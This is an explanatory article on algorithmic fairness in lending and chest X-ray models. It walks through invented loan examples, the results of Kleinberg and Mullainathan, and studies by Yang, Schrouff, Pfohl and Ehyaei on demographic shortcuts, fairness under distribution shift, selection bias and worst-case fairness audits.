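Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for loans.

| Steady income | Savings | Probability of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 200 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 85% | 150 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 70% | 100 | 125 |
| No | No | 50% | 50 | 225 |

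The lender can make 250 loans. A model that uses only income puts 500 people in its top cell, so the lender picks among them at random.

| Rule for choosing 250 borrowers | Share who repay | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 90.0% | 30% |
| Income only, but D applicants with income and savings go first | 90.6% | 38% |
| Income and group membership | 90.7% | 0% |
| Income and savings | 95.0% | 20% |

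Moving 50 people to the front of the queue improves on the income-only model in both respects, as the theorem implies. These 50 are as likely to repay as anyone, but a model that ignores savings gives them the same score as riskier applicants.

The third row shows the incentive to use group membership. Among people with a steady income, 90.7% of A repay, compared with 88.3% of D, because more members of A have savings. A lender who cares only about repayment would give every loan to A, for a gain of 0.7 percentage points. If the lender also knew everyone's savings, group membership would add nothing. A lender who is not allowed to use group membership could still get part of the gain from a proxy for it, such as postcode.

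The last row shows why the theorem is not a case for larger models. Using savings for everybody raises repayment but lowers D's share from 30% to 20%, since savings are rarer in D. At this number of loans, no rule that ignores group membership beats the income-only model on both measures. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but the proof constructs it by treating members of the two groups differently, sometimes with a random choice among identical applicants. A law may forbid treating the groups differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could also be regions or types of school, which selection procedures often take into account openly.

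A strict limit on the number of features can make group membership the most useful feature. Suppose people are creditworthy if they have at least two of three traits, and each trait is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, independently of the others. If the groups are equally large and the lender accepts half the applicants, 91.0% of borrowers are creditworthy when the lender chooses by any single trait, and 97.2% when it chooses by group. Yet group has no effect on creditworthiness once all three traits are known.

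In a field experiment on hiring, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial disparities in employers' responses grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Employers who lost this feature may have relied more on race.

### When the argument does not apply

A lower average value for D does not guarantee that every simple predictor can be strictly improved. In a counterexample from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the average is 0.182 for A and 0.174 for D. But among applicants with the more important of two features, D averages 0.825 and A 0.72, and D is also slightly ahead among applicants without it. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when similar members are compared. Adding group membership to a model that uses only that feature helps D, and the resulting simple predictor cannot be strictly improved.

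The results also do not cover every small model. A logistic regression or a points-based scorecard adds up weights instead of averaging within cells, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models. They assume the decision-maker knows the true value for every combination of features, but a real lender has to estimate those values, and a detailed model may estimate them badly for a small group.

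Equity here means a share of the loans, not a gap in error rates. A model could give D more loans and still refuse a larger fraction of D's good borrowers. The theory therefore doesn't rank small and large models by fairness in general, but it does undermine the assumption that a small model is fair because it is small. The tests by Gardner and colleagues, in which overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, also give that assumption little support.

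### Demographic shortcuts in X-ray models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fairness measured on one collection of X-rays holds on others. They used six chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and trained 3,456 neural networks on one of them, MIMIC-CXR from Boston. The networks covered every combination of four tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race together.

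The fairness gap for the three conditions was the difference between two groups in the share of cases the network missed. For "no finding", it was the difference in the share of ill patients the network classified as healthy. With ordinary training (ERM), the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information each network encoded by freezing the network and training a logistic regression to predict the attribute from its internal features. Networks that encoded more tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for "no finding" with sex and race, 0.81 for enlarged hearts and age, 0.71 for fluid and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lungs and sex. These correlations suggest that the networks used demographic attributes as shortcuts but don't prove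 it, because a network can encode an attribute without using it.

On the original data, methods designed to remove the shortcuts worked well, including Group DRO and DANN. DANN trains a second network to predict the attribute from the first network's internal features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients, which both methods could close while keeping a similar AUC.

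Fairer networks did worse on other measures. For "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and between −0.45 and −0.73 for the other attributes. Fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores, two measures of how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms.

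### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on the other five datasets. In all 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, much like accuracy on the line. Fairness carried over far less consistently. For fluid and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more, so in half of them the fairness gap in Boston was a weak or misleading guide to the gap elsewhere.

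A simple identity shows where a new gap comes from:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognize "no finding" on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which the network wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Removing the 0.1-point gap at Stanford would have barely reduced the gap in Boston. Across the tasks and attributes they examined, a significant part of the gap after the shift arose because the shift increased errors more for some groups than for others.

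### Choosing a model that encodes less

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network using only the original data. They kept the networks whose validation AUC was within 5% of the best ordinary one, applied each rule, and measured how much the chosen network's fairness gap in the new environment exceeded the smallest gap available. They averaged this difference over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute.

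Networks from which the demographic attribute was hardest to predict stayed fairer on average than networks chosen for the smallest original fairness gap. The p-value for this comparison was 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ when encoding of the attribute was measured by prediction accuracy, and about 2 × 10⁻¹² when measured by AUC. In a separate comparison of training methods, DANN had the smallest average excess gap, with a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ against ERM.

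These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the test probably compared 1,000 random resamples of the results for each rule. Drawing more resamples would make the p-values smaller without adding any patients or hospitals. The 42 combinations also share datasets and networks, so they are not independent. The study is reasonable evidence that encoding less helps, but its p-values do not show how much it helps.

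The result also does not support using few features in general. Every network received the whole X-ray, and the successful rule targeted one kind of information that was likely to mislead. This is closer to judging each proxy separately, which also requires subject knowledge. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a direct cause of some differences in disease risk, as with breast cancer. A model for such a disease should depend on sex as much as the true effect warrants, so removing all trace of it would be a mistake.

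### Why the structure of the shift matters

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, argue that whether a fairness remedy works depends strongly on the structure of the shift. They use conditional independence tests to find which relationships have changed. In two medical applications, these tests helped explain why fairness failed to transfer, and some of the real shifts were more complex than researchers often assume.

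The share of good rural borrowers whom a lender's fixed model refuses depends only on those borrowers' features. If a recession makes default more common without changing good borrowers' features, the gap in this error rate between rural and urban borrowers stays the same. If rural borrowers switch phones, the gap can change. The lender would therefore want to test whether features are independent of region among people with the same outcome and group, but this requires some outcomes from the new region, which the lender may not have yet.

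In the X-ray study, Yang and colleagues found significant shifts between datasets both in how common each condition was and in the images themselves, and these affected most demographic groups. Balancing the Boston test set, so that each demographic combination had the same size and disease rate, reduced some gaps but left others significant.

### What a gap between groups can mean

Groups can differ from one another in the same ways that environments do. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups, no matter how much representative data it learns from.

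Suppose low-risk applicants default 5% of the time and high-risk applicants 40% of the time, in both urban and rural areas. A lender knows each applicant's risk category and refuses the high-risk ones. High-risk applicants make up 200 of every 1,000 urban applicants and 500 of every 1,000 rural applicants.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers | 880 | 775 |
| Good borrowers refused | 120 | 300 |
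| Share refused | 13.6% | 38.7% |

The gap is 25 points, although the lender treats identical applicants identically and estimates every risk correctly. To check whether the mix of features explains a gap like this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's mix. Weighting all applicants so that half are high-risk gives a refusal rate of 38.7% among good borrowers, the same as the rural rate. The mix therefore explains the entire gap. That does not make the gap acceptable, but it means that better estimates from the same features would not close it. A new feature that identified the good borrowers among the high-risk applicants might close the gap.

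The right variable to match depends on the causal structure, which Pfohl and colleagues represent with causal graphs. The table covers models that do not use group membership.

| How the groups differ | What explains unequal performance |
|---|---|
| Different features, same outcome rate for each set of features | The mix of features |
| Different outcome rates, same features among people with the same outcome | The mix of outcomes |
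| Different outcome rates among people with the same features, for other reasons | Neither mix alone |

In the last case, a model that also uses group membership can predict better. If that model is the best possible one for every group, the remaining gaps come from differences between the groups' distributions of predicted risk.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poor model can pass these checks. In the lending example, a model that refused applicants by an arbitrary rule about their risk category would also show no difference between urban and rural applicants after reweighting, because it treats people with the same features alike. The lender can use the check to explain a gap, but still has to test whether the model fits each group well.

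They also tested models on US census records, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When predicting who had public health insurance, adding group membership improved performance for nearly all groups, and the mix of features generally did not explain the gaps. When predicting high income, the improvements were smaller and the mix of features explained more of the gaps. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumption that group membership has no effect once the features are known is therefore more plausible for the income task than for the insurance task.

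Removing group membership from the inputs may also change little. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the other features identify the group almost perfectly, the best model without group membership behaves like the best model with it. This is a real possibility for X-rays, because networks can predict race and sex from them.

### Missing records

The comparisons above assume that the records represent the people the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues examine selection bias, where some people are missing from the records. If inclusion depends only on the recorded features or only on group, the best model that uses both the features and group still gives correct probabilities for the full population. A lender that has repayment records only for people it approved can meet this condition if it approved them on recorded features alone.

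That guarantee disappears if inclusion depends on the outcome together with the features or the group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rural borrowers default but half of those defaults never reach the records. The lender then sees 100 defaults among 900 borrowers, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. A model trained on these records will underestimate rural risk, but will look well calibrated on a validation set with the same omission. Reweighting the existing records cannot reveal the problem unless someone knows how the defaults went missing. A fairness gap can stay hidden in the same way, so a lender should investigate how each group's outcomes enter its records before comparing models by fairness.

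### Auditing the worst gap near the data

A lender that cannot observe the next environment can ask how large the fairness gap could become if the data changed slightly. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) calculate the largest gap under any distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the observed one. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement of cases needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many cases move and how far.

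The calculation is easiest to follow in the version where no single case may move further than δ. Let the gap be the share of good rural borrowers refused minus the share of good urban borrowers refused. To widen it, an imaginary adversary changes rural applicants' features just enough to turn acceptances into refusals, and urban applicants' features just enough to do the opposite. Only applicants within δ of the model's decision boundary can switch, so

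worst gap against rural borrowers = observed gap + share of good rural borrowers narrowly accepted + share of good urban borrowers narrowly refused.

The audit swaps the groups to find the worst gap against urban borrowers, then takes the larger of the two gaps. Another version limits the average movement across applicants instead. The adversary then moves the applicants who increase the gap most per unit of movement, until it reaches that limit.

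The audit can reverse a choice between two models. For both models in this invented example, the worst gap against urban borrowers is smaller than the worst gap in the other direction.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, urban / rural | 10% / 12% | 10% / 15% |
| Observed gap | 2 points | 5 points |
| Good rural borrowers narrowly accepted | 9% | 3% |
| Good urban borrowers narrowly refused | 4% | 1% |
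| Worst gap within δ | 15 points | 9 points |

A lender that looked only at validation results would choose Model 1. If it expected applicants in the next region to differ by up to δ, it would have a reason to choose Model 2, which has fewer people close to its boundary. The lender cannot choose by the number of features alone. For example, a short scorecard gives many applicants the same score, and if that score is just above the cutoff, a small change could affect all of them.

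Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit:

worst gap ≤ observed gap + (share of all applicants within δ of the boundary) / (share of all applicants in the smaller group).

Here the groups are good rural and good urban borrowers. If 4% of applicants are near the boundary and good rural borrowers make up 20% of applicants, the second term is 20 points. If they make up only 5%, the term is 80 points, which is too large to be of much use. Fairness is therefore hard to certify for small groups, even when the observed gap is small.

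Sampling alone can make fairness scores unreliable. Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly measured a fixed model's fairness on random samples of 1,000 cases, and the results varied widely on some datasets. They prove that, with enough data, the worst-case fairness gap calculated from a sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true population gap. They tested this on home equity credit applications by training 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 cases, with δ set to 0.01. The calculated worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap on the full dataset, as intended. But the samples came from that dataset, so the test shows protection against sampling error rather than against a move to another region.

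The guarantee holds only for shifts within δ, and a new hospital or country may be much further away. A lender with data from several regions could measure the distances between them to choose a realistic δ, though a large δ may produce a limit that no useful model meets. The audit also assumes that the recorded outcomes and group memberships are correct, so it would not detect the missing rural defaults. Its theory requires a score that changes smoothly with the features, which excludes tree ensembles. The experiments covered logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. A lender choosing between a tree ensemble and a logistic regression would need another way to compare their worst gaps, such as leaving each region out of training in turn and testing both models on it.
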